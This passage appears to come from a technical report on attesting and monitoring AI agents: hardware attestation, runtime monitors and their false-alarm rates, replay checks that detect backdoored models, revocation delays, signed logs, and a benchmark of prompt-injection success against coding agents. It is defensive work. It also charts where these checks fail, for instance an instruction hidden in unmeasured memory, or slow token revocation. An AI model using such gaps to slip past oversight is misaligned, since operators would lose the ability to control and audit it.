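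Sokolov reported the fault to Veraison on 28 June. A contributor proposed a code change on 10 July, and a maintainer approved it. That change makes the nonce available and adds tests for replay, but an operator who installs it still needs a policy rule that rejects a mismatch.

### TRACE, a shared format for evidence

Each agent system described so far has its own form of evidence, so a service that dealt with several would need separate software for each. Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is an open specification for a common format. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August 2026 that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, had contributed TRACE to the foundation. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed the specification, and the foundation will provide neutral governance.

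According to the project's own description, *TRACE v0.1* (2026), a record is a single signed file that ties together:

- the policy under which the agent ran
- the verified hardware environment
- the classification of the data it used
- the tools it called

Infosecurity Magazine (2026) also lists the software that the agent ran. TRACE uses existing standards where it can, including the roles from RFC 9334 and a draft standard for public logs.

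A record of tool calls could help expose tampering. If the repair agent's record included an email tool, an auditor could see that it didn't belong. This would work only if the recording component captured every call, including those that a modified loop tried to make by another route.

Version 0.1 of the format is a developer preview and may change in incompatible ways before version 1.0. Infosecurity Magazine reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the reference library in about ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the count doesn't measure how many organisations use it.

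Imran Siddique of OPAQUE argues in Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* (2026) that runtime evidence works as a standard only if the vendor producing it doesn't control it. The foundation's governance addresses who controls the format, but the hardware signatures still come from companies such as AMD and Intel, which helped develop TRACE.

### Limits of protected hardware

An attacker who extracted a signing key from a chip could sign any measurement. They might try to get the key through a physical attack, such as opening the chip and probing it, or a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from information such as the timing of operations. Bodea and colleagues exclude both from Omega's protections. Spina and colleagues rely on the cloud provider to prevent physical attacks and reject firmware with known flaws, but accept that undiscovered side channels remain a risk.

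A company also has to trust whoever signs the evidence. For AMD and Intel processors this can be the chip maker alone, though some cloud providers verify the chip's report themselves and give the customer their own signed statement. Proof-of-Guardrail and the prototype by Wang and Tian both use Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon's system measures the code and signs the report. This can protect a user from a dishonest developer who rents the server, but offers little protection against Amazon. Spina and colleagues ask operators to disclose who signs each piece of evidence, so customers can decide whether to accept it.

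The host also controls whether the machine runs. It can't forge a PASS without the keys, but it can stop the TEE or block its reports, and the company would then withdraw access from an unmodified agent.

Cost may matter more for small deployments. Jin and colleagues needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 price of an ordinary server that could run the same agent, mainly because the whole protected system had to fit in memory. The difference is about $130 a month, which is a lot for a hobbyist's chatbot but little for an agent that can change a company's code. Omega reduces the cost per agent by having agents share one confidential virtual machine. In tests with many idle agents, it used only 1.54 gibibytes more memory than ordinary containers.

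Finally, a TEE can't measure what runs on someone else's server. The agents in Jin and colleagues' experiments called an outside model and could use outside tools such as web search. The program in the TEE can check a server's certificate to confirm that it reached the right server, but the certificate doesn't show what code the server runs. A supplier could also run its tools in a TEE and provide its own reports, but the agent would then need reference values for the supplier's software and new ones for each update.

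## Runtime indicators between checks

A company can also watch the agent's behavior for the effects of a modification. If someone edits the repair agent's prompt just after a check, the edit may not show up until the next check. But the agent might contact an unfamiliar server within seconds, and a monitor can raise an alert then, without waiting for the agent to request a credential. Some of the evidence is also protected from an intruder. For example, the repository's server keeps its own record of every call, and someone who controls only the agent's machine can't edit it.

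### Five kinds of indicator

Runtime indicators differ in what the monitor observes. None of them proves tampering, because ordinary events can produce the same signs:

| What the monitor observes | Example | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files and tool descriptions | The repair agent's approval setting changes when no update is due | A supplier corrects a spelling mistake in a tool's description |
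| Tool calls and their order | The agent calls an unregistered email tool, or submits a fix before running the tests | A developer adds an approved tool but forgets to register it |
| Token use | The agent's token arrives from a new network, or the agent asks for access to a second repository | The cloud provider moves the agent to another data centre |
| Processes and network destinations | The test runner connects to an unknown server | A new test downloads a package from a new site |
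| Signed logs | The repository's server has a record of 41 calls and the agent's log has 40 | A network failure loses a record |

Watching configuration files comes closest to measuring the scaffold. A monitor can hash a settings file as soon as it changes, so it can detect an edit on disk almost immediately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists changes to the prompt or model and abnormal call patterns among the reasons to revoke an agent's access. It also recommends requiring a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or a tool server changes its descriptions.

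Spotting an unregistered tool is simple, but checking the order of calls is harder. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that harmful sequences are rarely visible in any single call. A payment may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. The monitor therefore has to keep a record of earlier calls and check the whole sequence against a rule. The workflows operators register in Goswami's scheme could supply such rules.

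A monitor usually checks token use by comparing the agent with its own past. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example of this kind of comparison using response time, for an agent that averages 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15. The monitor raises an alert when a reading is more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, from the average, so 280 milliseconds triggers an alert but 230 doesn't. If a company applied this limit to every call, and response times followed a bell curve, about 0.27% of normal calls would fall outside it, which is about three false alarms an hour for an agent making 1,000 calls an hour.

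Process and network monitoring can fail to distinguish an agent from other software. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests a detector for unapproved agents on company computers, and pairs one agent with a harmless "twin". Both run the same script, use the same shell and connect in the same pattern, but to different remote services, so a rule that ignores the service has to flag both or neither. Tampering is harder to detect because a modified repair agent may use the same services as before.

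Prompt injection can also cause most of these signs, so an alert alone doesn't show whether anyone has changed the scaffold. It does give the company a reason to measure the scaffold immediately.

### How often monitors are wrong

Published false-alarm rates vary widely. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study of formal monitors, which check recorded runs against precise rules about the order of events. The monitors caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. If a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a day and one involves a modified scaffold, monitors like these would produce about 293 false alarms and at most one true one, so the company could not sensibly let them cut off access automatically.

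*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews several detectors that work from recorded runs. One of them, TraceAegis, reached an F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. (F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect score is 1.) Another detector raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data.

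False alarms also do more harm when they interrupt people. *Detecting Shadow AI* estimates that each one takes a few minutes of a security analyst's time, but that users stop trusting a detector within a day if it interrupts every software build.

A monitor that raises no alerts may be missing problems. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests a cheap monitor that reads the agent's existing records and takes about 7 microseconds per run. The experimenters corrupted 374 tool calls while keeping them valid in form. The part of the monitor that checks tool calls flagged 3.2% of these runs and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without corruption. It did no better than chance because the corrupted calls had executed normally and left nothing for it to detect.

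### AEGIS

A monitor can be more precise if it takes into account what the agent's current job requires. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to high-performance computing clusters, where many users share machines and storage. Its system, AEGIS, is designed to deal with agents that an attacker has misdirected through prompt injection or a compromised tool. AEGIS checks the agent's actions whatever their cause, so it should also catch a modified scaffold that makes an agent exceed its limits.

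AEGIS works as follows:

1. The operator writes a profile of limits for the job, chooses a template, or has a language model derive the limits from the job's description. They cover files, network destinations, tools, running time, memory and the sharing of data with other agents.
2. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the cluster's scheduler, so that nobody can substitute a looser one.
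3. A program on each machine records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, connects or sends data to another machine, or starts a program. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel.
4. Once a second by default, this program signs its evidence and sends it to a central verifier.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile. It also compares agents with one another, and raises an alert if one writes to a file that another soon reads.
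6. Depending on the severity, AEGIS slows the job down, removes its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

Li and colleagues tested four types of attack three times each on a cluster machine, and AEGIS detected all of them. In three of the types, the hostile instructions came from a shared data file, another user's job on the same machine, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, several agents worked together to smuggle data out.

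The median detection delay was about 50 milliseconds with evidence every tenth of a second, 500 milliseconds with evidence every second, and 5 seconds with evidence every ten seconds. These figures partly reflect the test design, because each attack began midway through an interval. An attack at a random moment would take the same time to detect on average, but could take up to a full interval. The attacks had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, and even 50 bytes is enough for a password.

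At the default setting, the verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. Recording the agent's actions can add more overhead. In stress tests that only opened or read files, those operations took 24% and 28% longer, respectively, which Li and colleagues treat as a worst case.

AEGIS raised no alerts during six harmless workflows with 42 actions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action, at 95% confidence.

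A separate simulation tested which parts of the system mattered. Turning off any one of four specialised checks let one of the four attacks through. One of these checks, a search for known injection phrases, is off by default, so the default version would have caught three. A profile that only restricted file paths caught none. For comparison, data-leak prevention on the network, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two, and an analysis of each agent's behaviour in isolation caught none.

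Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS is only as effective as the profile. If the repair agent's profile lets it edit the whole repository, a new line in its prompt permitting changes to the login code breaks no limit. Excluding the login code from every profile would stop the agent from doing legitimate work there, such as fixing the broken login test. But each profile covers only one job, so an operator could allow access to the login code only when the job requires it.

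AEGIS also assumes that the kernel, collector and scheduler are trustworthy. Hardware-signed evidence about the kernel, as in Spina and colleagues' framework, could support the first assumption. AEGIS responds after a violation, so a single harmful action may already be complete.

### Checking outputs by replay

Zhou proposes using *replay* to check whether the agent did its permitted work with the approved model, which limits on actions don't show. A verifier takes an input from the agent's records, runs the approved model on it with the same settings, and compares the new output with the recorded one. The sender of each input signs its hash, so a modified agent can't later substitute a different one.

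Replay examines work the agent has already done. If an intruder replaces the model for five minutes and then restores the original, the outputs from those five minutes remain in the records, and replaying one of them could expose the swap.

Replay is less dependable for detecting a changed system prompt, because the verifier itself has to supply the approved one. If it reuses an altered prompt from the record, the approved model will follow the altered instructions again and the outputs may match. Zhou's protocol takes the model and tools from the agent's certificate and the input from the record, but doesn't specify which of the two the system prompt comes from.

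#### The nine-model study

Language models often give slightly different answers to the same input, so the verifier needs a threshold for how similar two outputs must be. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers on 100 prompts covering six types of task, running each prompt ten times per model with the randomness setting at zero. Zhou reports 15,120 comparisons between pairs of outputs and 5,400 model calls, although this design would require 9,000 calls.

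Zhou compared the outputs in four ways: matching characters in the same positions (CharMatch), words in common (Jaccard), weighted word counts (TF-IDF) and short character sequences (n-grams). For each measure, Zhou chose the threshold with the highest *Youden's J*, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

| Measure | Mean similarity, same model | Mean similarity, different models | F1 | Youden's J |
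|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.710 | 0.321 | 0.876 | 0.592 |
| CharMatch | 0.538 | 0.114 | 0.873 | 0.572 |
| Character n-grams | 0.871 | 0.640 | 0.855 | 0.538 |
| TF-IDF | 0.839 | 0.586 | 0.844 | 0.466 |

J is a more useful guide here than F1, although the F1 scores look better. With a J of 0.592, a threshold that catches 90% of substituted outputs would also flag at least 31% of honest ones. F1 depends on the mix of pairs in the test. If the test had equal numbers of same-model and different-model pairs, a J of 0.592 couldn't produce an F1 above 0.83.

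Zhou suggests flagging an output if any of the four measures falls below its threshold. This would catch more substitutions, but it would also produce at least as many false alarms as any one measure used alone at the same threshold.

Results also depend heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a mean CharMatch of 0.987 with its own earlier answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.617, and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169, not far above the average of 0.114 between different models. The three reasoning models in the study were among the four least repeatable. Replay would therefore suit an agent built on a model like Haiku 4.5 much better than one built on a typical reasoning model.

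In another experiment, Zhou trained hidden backdoors into three small open models and replayed ordinary prompts. Replay detected at least 90% of the altered models in all 357 configurations, and about 99% on average with ten prompts. The backdoor training had also changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts. Zhou notes that subtler methods might leave fewer traces.

#### What a run of passes proves

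Suppose a modified agent would fail the comparison on a fraction p of its inputs. If the verifier replays n inputs at random, the agent passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, the verifier can reject any value of p that would make this probability smaller than a chosen significance level α. The largest value it can't reject gives Zhou's bound on the undetected failure rate ε:

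ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05 and n = 100, the bound is 1 − 0.05^0.01, or about 3%. At 95% confidence, an agent that passes 100 checks could fail on up to about 3% of its inputs. Ten passes give a bound of 26%, 50 give 5.8%, and 1,000 give 0.3%. Zhou's table uses the stricter α = 0.01, for which 100 passes give 4.5%.

For an agent that makes 1,000 calls an hour, 3% is 30 calls, and all 30 could involve the login code. The bound is valid only if the replayed inputs are a random sample of the agent's real work. Replaying a fixed set of test prompts would provide little evidence of how the agent treats unusual inputs.

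Unmodified agents can fail replays too. One that passes each replay 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row. A company would have to either tolerate a few failures, which weakens the bound, or investigate each one.

Chains of agents are also harder to check by replay. If the patcher's outputs are repeatable but the planner's aren't, replay can show that the patcher handled the planner's instructions faithfully, but not that those instructions came from the approved planner. Zhou therefore recommends putting the most repeatable models early in a chain.

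### From an alert to loss of access

An alert stops the agent only if the services that accept the agent's token learn of it. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for passing such alerts between companies and services. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages about access, which are intended for "human or robotic users". *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) reports that the OpenID Foundation approved the standards in September 2025, after tens of companies had worked on them for over six years.

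According to slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, each message is a signed token in a continuing stream. The sender can push messages to the receiver, or the receiver can request new ones. The receiver acknowledges each message.

For the repair agent, the process might run like this:

1. A monitor sees the agent call an unregistered email tool and alerts the authority that issues its tokens.
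2. The authority sends the repository's server a "session revoked" message.
3. The server refuses the agent's current token, even though it hasn't expired.
4. The agent requests a new token, and the authority demands a fresh measurement first.

In the last step, an alert triggers an unscheduled attestation. If the scaffold reports its own measurement, a match shouldn't be enough to clear the alert.

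The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) has no message for a changed scaffold. The best fit is "risk level change", which gives a level of low, medium or high and a reason, while "device compliance change" could describe the machine the agent runs on. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but not risk levels. A company that deals with many outside services may therefore do best to send "session revoked", even though it is blunter.

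Instead of ending the session, receivers can reduce the agent's privileges or apply the access policy again before letting it continue, as Kasselman and colleagues also suggest. If an alert is uncertain, a receiver might suspend the repair agent's permission to submit changes but still let it read files.

### Measured delays

*Continuous access evaluation* is Microsoft's use of these standards in Entra ID, its identity service. Without it, an account's existing token may not expire for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account. In *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), the security company ERNW measured how much continuous access evaluation helps. It triggered eight kinds of event on four services, three times each, and tried the token every ten seconds until the service refused it.

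SharePoint and Teams usually refused access within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had explicitly revoked access. Microsoft Graph, a general interface to the company's services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Rules about network location took effect at once, because the service can directly check where a request comes from. Alerts about a high-risk user often took two to five minutes, since Entra ID first had to calculate the risk. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes.

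A small experiment shows how quickly an alert can lead to revoked access when every component is close together. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran a records service, two clients and a decoy server on one cloud machine. Legitimate clients had no reason to use the decoy. When an attacking client with a valid token logged in to it, the alert caused a gateway to revoke that client's access. The gateway refused the client's next request for records no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began, while the other client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single observation, and an earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds.

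At 1,000 calls an hour, the delays translate into calls as follows:

| Route from event to refusal | Delay | Calls before refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ghifiardi's single machine | 0.3 seconds | Fewer than 1 |
| SharePoint and Teams, most events | 10–40 seconds | 3–11 |
| Exchange, slow cases | 5 minutes | 83 |
| Microsoft's stated upper limit | 15 minutes | 250 |
| Entra ID without continuous evaluation | Up to 90 minutes | Up to 1,500 |

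Exposure also includes the time before the alert. If a monitor took half a second to detect a change and a service took 40 seconds to respond, exposure would last about 41 seconds, compared with an average of 45 minutes under SPIRE's default settings.

But ERNW's events mostly concerned people's accounts, and support for software is narrower. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the least predictable service in ERNW's tests. The feature responds when an administrator disables or deletes the identity, or when Microsoft detects a high risk. It doesn't support managed identities, which Microsoft creates and maintains for programs on its cloud.

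Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, only 33 supported continuous evaluation, and the client decides for each request whether to ask for a token that uses it. Some of these tokens last up to 28 hours, because revocation is meant to make expiry less important. A modified agent with such a token could keep its access for over a day if no listed event occurs. Changing an agent's prompt isn't a listed event, so the company's own monitor would have to trigger one.

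### Limiting the damage

Credentials can also run out after a fixed number of calls. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated an agent making 100 calls per unit of time. When the authority revoked a credential 60 units before it expired, the agent could still make 6,000 unauthorised calls. With a revocation notice that took five units to arrive, it could make 500. With a credential limited to 50 calls, it could make at most 50, because it then had to return to the authority, which refused to renew the credential.

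These totals follow directly from the settings, so the simulation illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't test a real system. A limit on calls is useful because it holds however fast the agent works. It applies to each credential separately, so an agent with five credentials could make five times as many calls. Someone other than the agent also has to count the calls, since modified software could miscount. Even a limit of 50 doesn't stop an attacker from submitting a backdoor, which takes only one call.

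Revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel requests the agent has already submitted, and nobody can recall information a recipient already has, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that the agent may have used its token to obtain another token or start a long job, either of which can outlast the original token. If the repair agent submitted a backdoor a minute before losing access, the company's release system might still deliver it to customers an hour later, so the company has to find and stop that release separately.

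Revoking access by mistake also does harm. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its prompt but used a decoy key it found instead, and lost access. Ghifiardi's design blocks a client for 15 minutes, which limits the harm from a mistake but would also let a modified agent back in unless someone investigated before the block ended.

### Signed logs and conversation records

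After an alert, the company has to find out what the agent did before anyone noticed the change. Suppose the repair agent passed a reliable check at 10:00 and a monitor raised an alert at 10:20. At 1,000 calls an hour, the company has about 333 calls to review. A good log lets it review those calls without searching the whole repository.

An ordinary log is weak evidence, because anyone who can write to the file can edit it. In a *hash-chained* log, each record includes the hash of the one before. If someone edits record 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 41. But if the chain is unsigned, someone who can replace the whole log can recompute all the hashes, and Ghifiardi acknowledges that the experiment's own logs have this weakness. Signatures remove the weakness unless the intruder also has the signing keys.

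In Zhou's ledger, the sender and the receiver both sign each record, which identifies them and their certificates and contains hashes of the input, the output and the agent's tool list. An investigator first checks the signatures and the chain, which took about 3.5 seconds for 100,000 records. The ledger stores only hashes to protect private data, so the investigator then asks the parties for the original messages and compares them with the hashes. Finally, the investigator checks the agents' certificates and replays the work of any agent whose model is repeatable enough.

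Kasselman and colleagues require logs that reveal tampering. Each entry must identify the agent, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. It must also include any posture assessment or risk level that influenced the decision, and any revocation with its cause. These fields would show when and why the agent's access changed, but not what the model read before it acted.

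*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, an Internet-Draft by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), proposes a common format for that fuller history. A record includes the user's messages, the model's replies, each tool call with its inputs and result, system events, and the model's reasoning where the provider makes it available. An investigator could then see that the repair agent began editing the login code at 10:07 without being asked. The record may also contain passwords and personal data, so the draft recommends rules for removing them.

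A valid signature shows who produced a record, not that the record is true. The draft's security section describes several ways in which records can fail:

- Nobody can detect a change made before signing. The software signs when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints, so the entries since the last checkpoint have no protection yet.
- Someone who steals the signing key can forge records, and the company then has to reject everything signed after the theft.
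- The signer supplies the timestamps. An independent timestamping service or public log is needed to confirm them.
- An agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. The format therefore names the recording software separately, so that a reader can judge how far to trust it.

Zhou's ledger depends on its operator not to omit records, and one missing record can prevent an investigator from tracing everything that followed from it. Replay also fails at a missing record, because the verifier no longer has a signed input.

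The repository server's own log can fill some of these gaps. If it includes a submission at 10:09 that is missing from the agent's log, the company knows about the submission and has reason to distrust the rest of the agent's log. Edits that the agent made only on its own machine don't appear in the server's log.

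## What a matching measurement does and does not show

Attestation compares a scaffold with an approved version, so the value of a match depends on what the measurement covers and how carefully someone reviewed the approved version. An attacker can change anything the measurement leaves out without breaking the match. But if the measurement includes parts that change during ordinary work, that work will look like tampering. The repair agent's conversation changes with every tool call, so a measurement that included it would fail about 1,000 times an hour.

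### Capability and context

Zhou proposes measuring an agent's capability (its model, tools and permissions) but not its context, which includes the user's instructions, stored memories and the conversation. Tool definitions and the conversation both reach the language model as text, but the scaffold handles them separately and can hash the definitions without the conversation. Zhou argues that existing identity and authorization systems don't distinguish capability from context, so an agent can acquire new tools and keep its credentials.

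The system prompt is hard to classify because it seldom changes, like a tool list, but influences which actions the agent chooses, like a conversation. Zhou's definition of capability leaves it out, while Goswami's checksum includes the prompt's template. Including the prompt seems better, because a company can approve a fixed prompt in advance and one added line can affect how the agent uses every tool.

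Confirming that an agent has a particular tool sometimes reveals little about what the agent can do. Zhou calls file reading and web search bounded, because their inputs and outputs have a limited form, and code execution unbounded. The repair agent's test runner is unbounded because it executes whatever code the tests contain. Its manifest entry may be accurate and never change, but the agent could still do almost anything through it. Zhou suggests either running such tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions, or monitoring them as they run.

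### Memory, templates and remote tools

Suppose the repair agent saves notes between tasks, and one of them reads "The login checks are out of date, so remove them when they fail." If the scaffold adds saved notes to later prompts, the note works much like a line in the system prompt. In Zhou's scheme, memories don't affect the hash, so the agent would keep its access. An attacker who can't edit a measured prompt undetected therefore has a good reason to put the same sentence in memory.

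Hashing the memory would reveal the malicious note, but every harmless note would also cause a mismatch. As a compromise, a company could keep permanent instructions in a measured file that a person approves, and leave the agent's own notes unmeasured but with a signed record of where each one came from. Those notes could still mislead the model, but an investigator could trace them.

Prompt templates raise a similar problem. The repair agent's prompt might read "Fix the test named [name]. The user reports: [report]." Goswami's checksum covers the fixed words, and a list of permitted substitutions limits what can fill the gaps. A rule could require the name to match a test in the repository, which would leave little room for an instruction. The report is harder to restrict because users can describe a bug in any words, so a rule that allows every description would also allow one containing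 a hidden instruction.

Goswami calls this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The authority checks the template, but the model later reads the completed prompt, and ordinary changes made in between are difficult to distinguish from prompt injection. The design is supposed to allow ordinary changes and reject injection, but Goswami says this is "yet to be tested" across a range of real situations. Hashing the completed prompt would close the gap, but the company would then have no reference value to compare the hash with, because nobody can approve a bug report before a user writes it.

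The supplier of a closed-source remote tool can also change the tool's code without changing its description, the only part that Zhou's scheme hashes. Zhou suggests that replay could catch such a change if it affects the agent's behaviour. This would work best for tools that always give the same answer to the same input. A search tool's results can change even when its code does not, and replaying a tool that submits code could submit it again. Replay would also miss a test runner that returned the correct results but secretly copied the files to its supplier, because its output would be unchanged.

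### Proving which program ran

In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger test of identity. They note that someone who steals an agent's key can sign the output of any program, so a signature shows who holds the key but not what code is running. Their system, BAID, runs the agent in a *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM), which executes a program and produces a mathematical proof that that program turned a given input into a given output. Others can check the proof without seeing the agent's private data. A modified program can't produce a valid proof for the approved one, so it can't pass the check by reporting an old hash.

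BAID stores each agent's identifier on a blockchain. The identifier includes a fingerprint of the program, a hash of its configuration and the identity of its owner. Authentication has three stages:

1. The agent proves that its operator's face matches the owner's stored template.
2. It proves that its configuration matches the hash on the blockchain.
3. For each turn of the conversation, it proves that the approved program handled the model's reply and any tool calls, and that the proof for the previous turn was valid.

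The model runs on a remote server. BAID can prove that a reply came from the right server, but not how the server produced it.

Zhou objects that when an agent finds new tools through an MCP server, its program stays the same, so the proof stays valid. This is correct for the program, but BAID also hashes the configuration. If the operator lists the permitted tools there, editing the list would cause a mismatch in the second stage. A tool the agent found during a task would probably still go undetected, because the second stage runs before the first turn.

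The proofs are also slow to generate. On an Apple M1 computer, the configuration proof took 31 seconds and each turn of the conversation took 38 to 40 seconds, although checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. At that speed, proving 1,000 turns would take about 11 hours, so the repair agent couldn't prove every call. BAID seems better suited to occasional, important actions, such as the laptop purchase in Lin and colleagues' example.

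### Freezing skills for a session

A runtime can also forbid tools acquired later. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* describes a runtime that verifies and loads every skill before it reads any outside input, then freezes the set until the session ends. If the agent tries to edit a skill, the runtime requests approval and logs the decision and the hashes from before and after, even if the edit is refused. An approved edit creates a new skill, which needs verification before the next session. Loading an additional skill requires a restart.

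Without this rule, an agent could load a verified skill and rewrite it a minute later. The rule depends on the runtime to enforce it, and the paper assumes that no attacker has compromised that runtime. In principle, a company could combine the two approaches by using a BAID proof to show that the approved runtime was running and relying on that runtime to enforce the freeze.

The scheme also treats approval and testing as separate matters. A signature shows that somebody endorsed a skill, not that the skill does only what its manifest declares. Each skill therefore has one of four verification levels:

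| Level | What somebody has done | Human approval for actions that the runtime can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing beyond any signature | Always |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill | Only for actions outside the manifest |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test among hostile agents | Only for actions outside the manifest |
| Formal | A tool has proved that the skill stays within its manifest | Only for actions outside the manifest |

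The formal level is still an aspiration. People who face constant approval requests start to approve them all without reading them, which is the reason for reducing approvals.

In the test among hostile agents, several agents try to delete or alter files. Every change to the files must then have an approved record in the runtime's log, and every record must correspond to a change. In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison caught every fault that the experiment introduced and raised no false alarms. But it checks only the type of operation and its target, so if the repair agent had approval to edit the login file and wrote a backdoor into it, the log and the file would still match.

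### Agents that change their own scaffolds

A frozen session doesn't suit an agent that improves its own tools as it works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review of 89 sources, describes agents that install plugins, connect to new tool servers, rewrite their system prompts or load retrained models. A company may approve one configuration and then receive the next call from a different one. If the repair agent installs a package to get a test running, it gains the package's capabilities, but its tool list still has the same three entries.

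The review suggests tying credentials to the agent's current configuration, which would include a hash of the system prompt, the model's name, a digest of the tool list and the agent's memory state. Any change would invalidate the credentials and require the agent to get fresh authorization. The review compares this to measured boot, in which a computer records a hash of each piece of software as it starts.

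This research direction is untested, and including memory would bring back the problem that Zhou's distinction avoids. If the repair agent saved a note after every call, it would need a new authorization every 3.6 seconds. A company could automate the approvals, but a process that approved every note would offer little protection. The review also notes that designers would need a meaningful way to hash natural language, since an ordinary hash doesn't distinguish a corrected comma from a reversed instruction.

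A less demanding version would require new authorization only after a significant change in capability. "Significant" would be difficult to define, because an agent can reach a dangerous configuration through a series of small edits, as in the example from Gertler and colleagues. The review leaves open whether agents should be able to extend themselves at all outside a controlled sandbox.

Even the less demanding version could limit the damage from prompt injection. According to the review, injected text can do lasting harm if it causes an agent to add a tool, because the agent can then do more for the rest of the session. A capability check would detect the new tool, though not the injected text.

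### The cost of approving every update

The more a company measures, the more legitimate updates it has to approve. The 520 certificate operations a year in Zhou's estimate would take about a twentieth of a second of computing time in total, but if a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each update, the reviews would take 130 hours a year.

Goswami's scheme requires operators to register new workflows as well as changed agents. Software could derive the workflows from an application's source code, but Goswami hasn't built this because supporting every programming language is hard. Operators can switch off workflow tracking instead, but this leaves some threats unaddressed. BAID also charges for updates, because each one changes a record on the blockchain. An update uses about 129,000 units of gas, Ethereum's unit for pricing computation, which is roughly a quarter of what registering an agent uses.

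Delays in registering new versions can create a security problem. If a developer fixes a flaw in the repair agent's loop, the fixed version won't match until somebody registers it, so the company has to keep running the flawed version or stop the agent. An automatic pipeline can register the fix within minutes, but it will register an attacker's version just as quickly if the attacker gets a change into the pipeline.

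### Harm from an intact scaffold

An agent can match its reference values and still do harm. Prompt injection works without changing the scaffold, and in Nguyen and Husain's tests attestation had no effect on it. The model can also make a mistake, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The approved design may also be unsafe, because of a careless setting or because somebody approved a malicious version.

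*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with coding agents and how much the agents' own security settings help. It tested Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, all running GLM-5.2, on 23 legitimate coding tasks. The agents encountered misleading material in the repository, instruction files, tool descriptions, stored records or outside services, depending on the task.

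Each task had separate checks for the requested work and for harmful effects. One task, for example, had nine checks for the work and five for harm. The checks examined files, databases and network records, and did not rely on the agent's account of what it had done. The team ran 2,500 trials, comparing each setting on and off where the product allowed it. The table gives the average changes for eight settings, in percentage points. Attack success is the share of harmful effects that occurred, and task completion is the share of work checks that passed.

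| Setting turned on | Attack success | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Approve actions automatically | +66.4 | +18.3 |
| Block network access | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Allow only listed commands | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| Restrict file locations | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| Block listed commands | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Treat the project as untrusted | −35.0 | −20.0 |
| Restrict MCP tools | −28.1 | +0.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |

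Automatic approval had the largest effect, raising attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. With it off, a second model reviewed each permission request, so the lower figure depends partly on that model's judgement. The misleading material in these trials was in repository files and outside services, which a measurement of the scaffold wouldn't have covered. If a company had approved a scaffold that had automatic approval turned on, every measurement could have matched while nearly all the attacks succeeded.

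Given the size of this effect, permission settings are probably among the most useful parts of a scaffold to measure. Because they belong to the scaffold, attestation can reveal that someone has turned on automatic approval in an agent that should ask first. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers make security settings verifiable.

Some protections interfered with legitimate work. Blocking the network reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also blocked downloads and other connections that the tasks required. Treating the project as untrusted reduced task completion only because Gemini CLI refused to start. Blocking listed commands improved completion, partly because it stopped some attacks that would have spoiled the requested work. Even with restrictions in place, an agent could use a permitted tool or command to do something it was not authorized to do.

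These rates come from one model on tasks designed to mislead it, so they don't estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary use. A model that resisted injection better would probably have lower rates in every setting.

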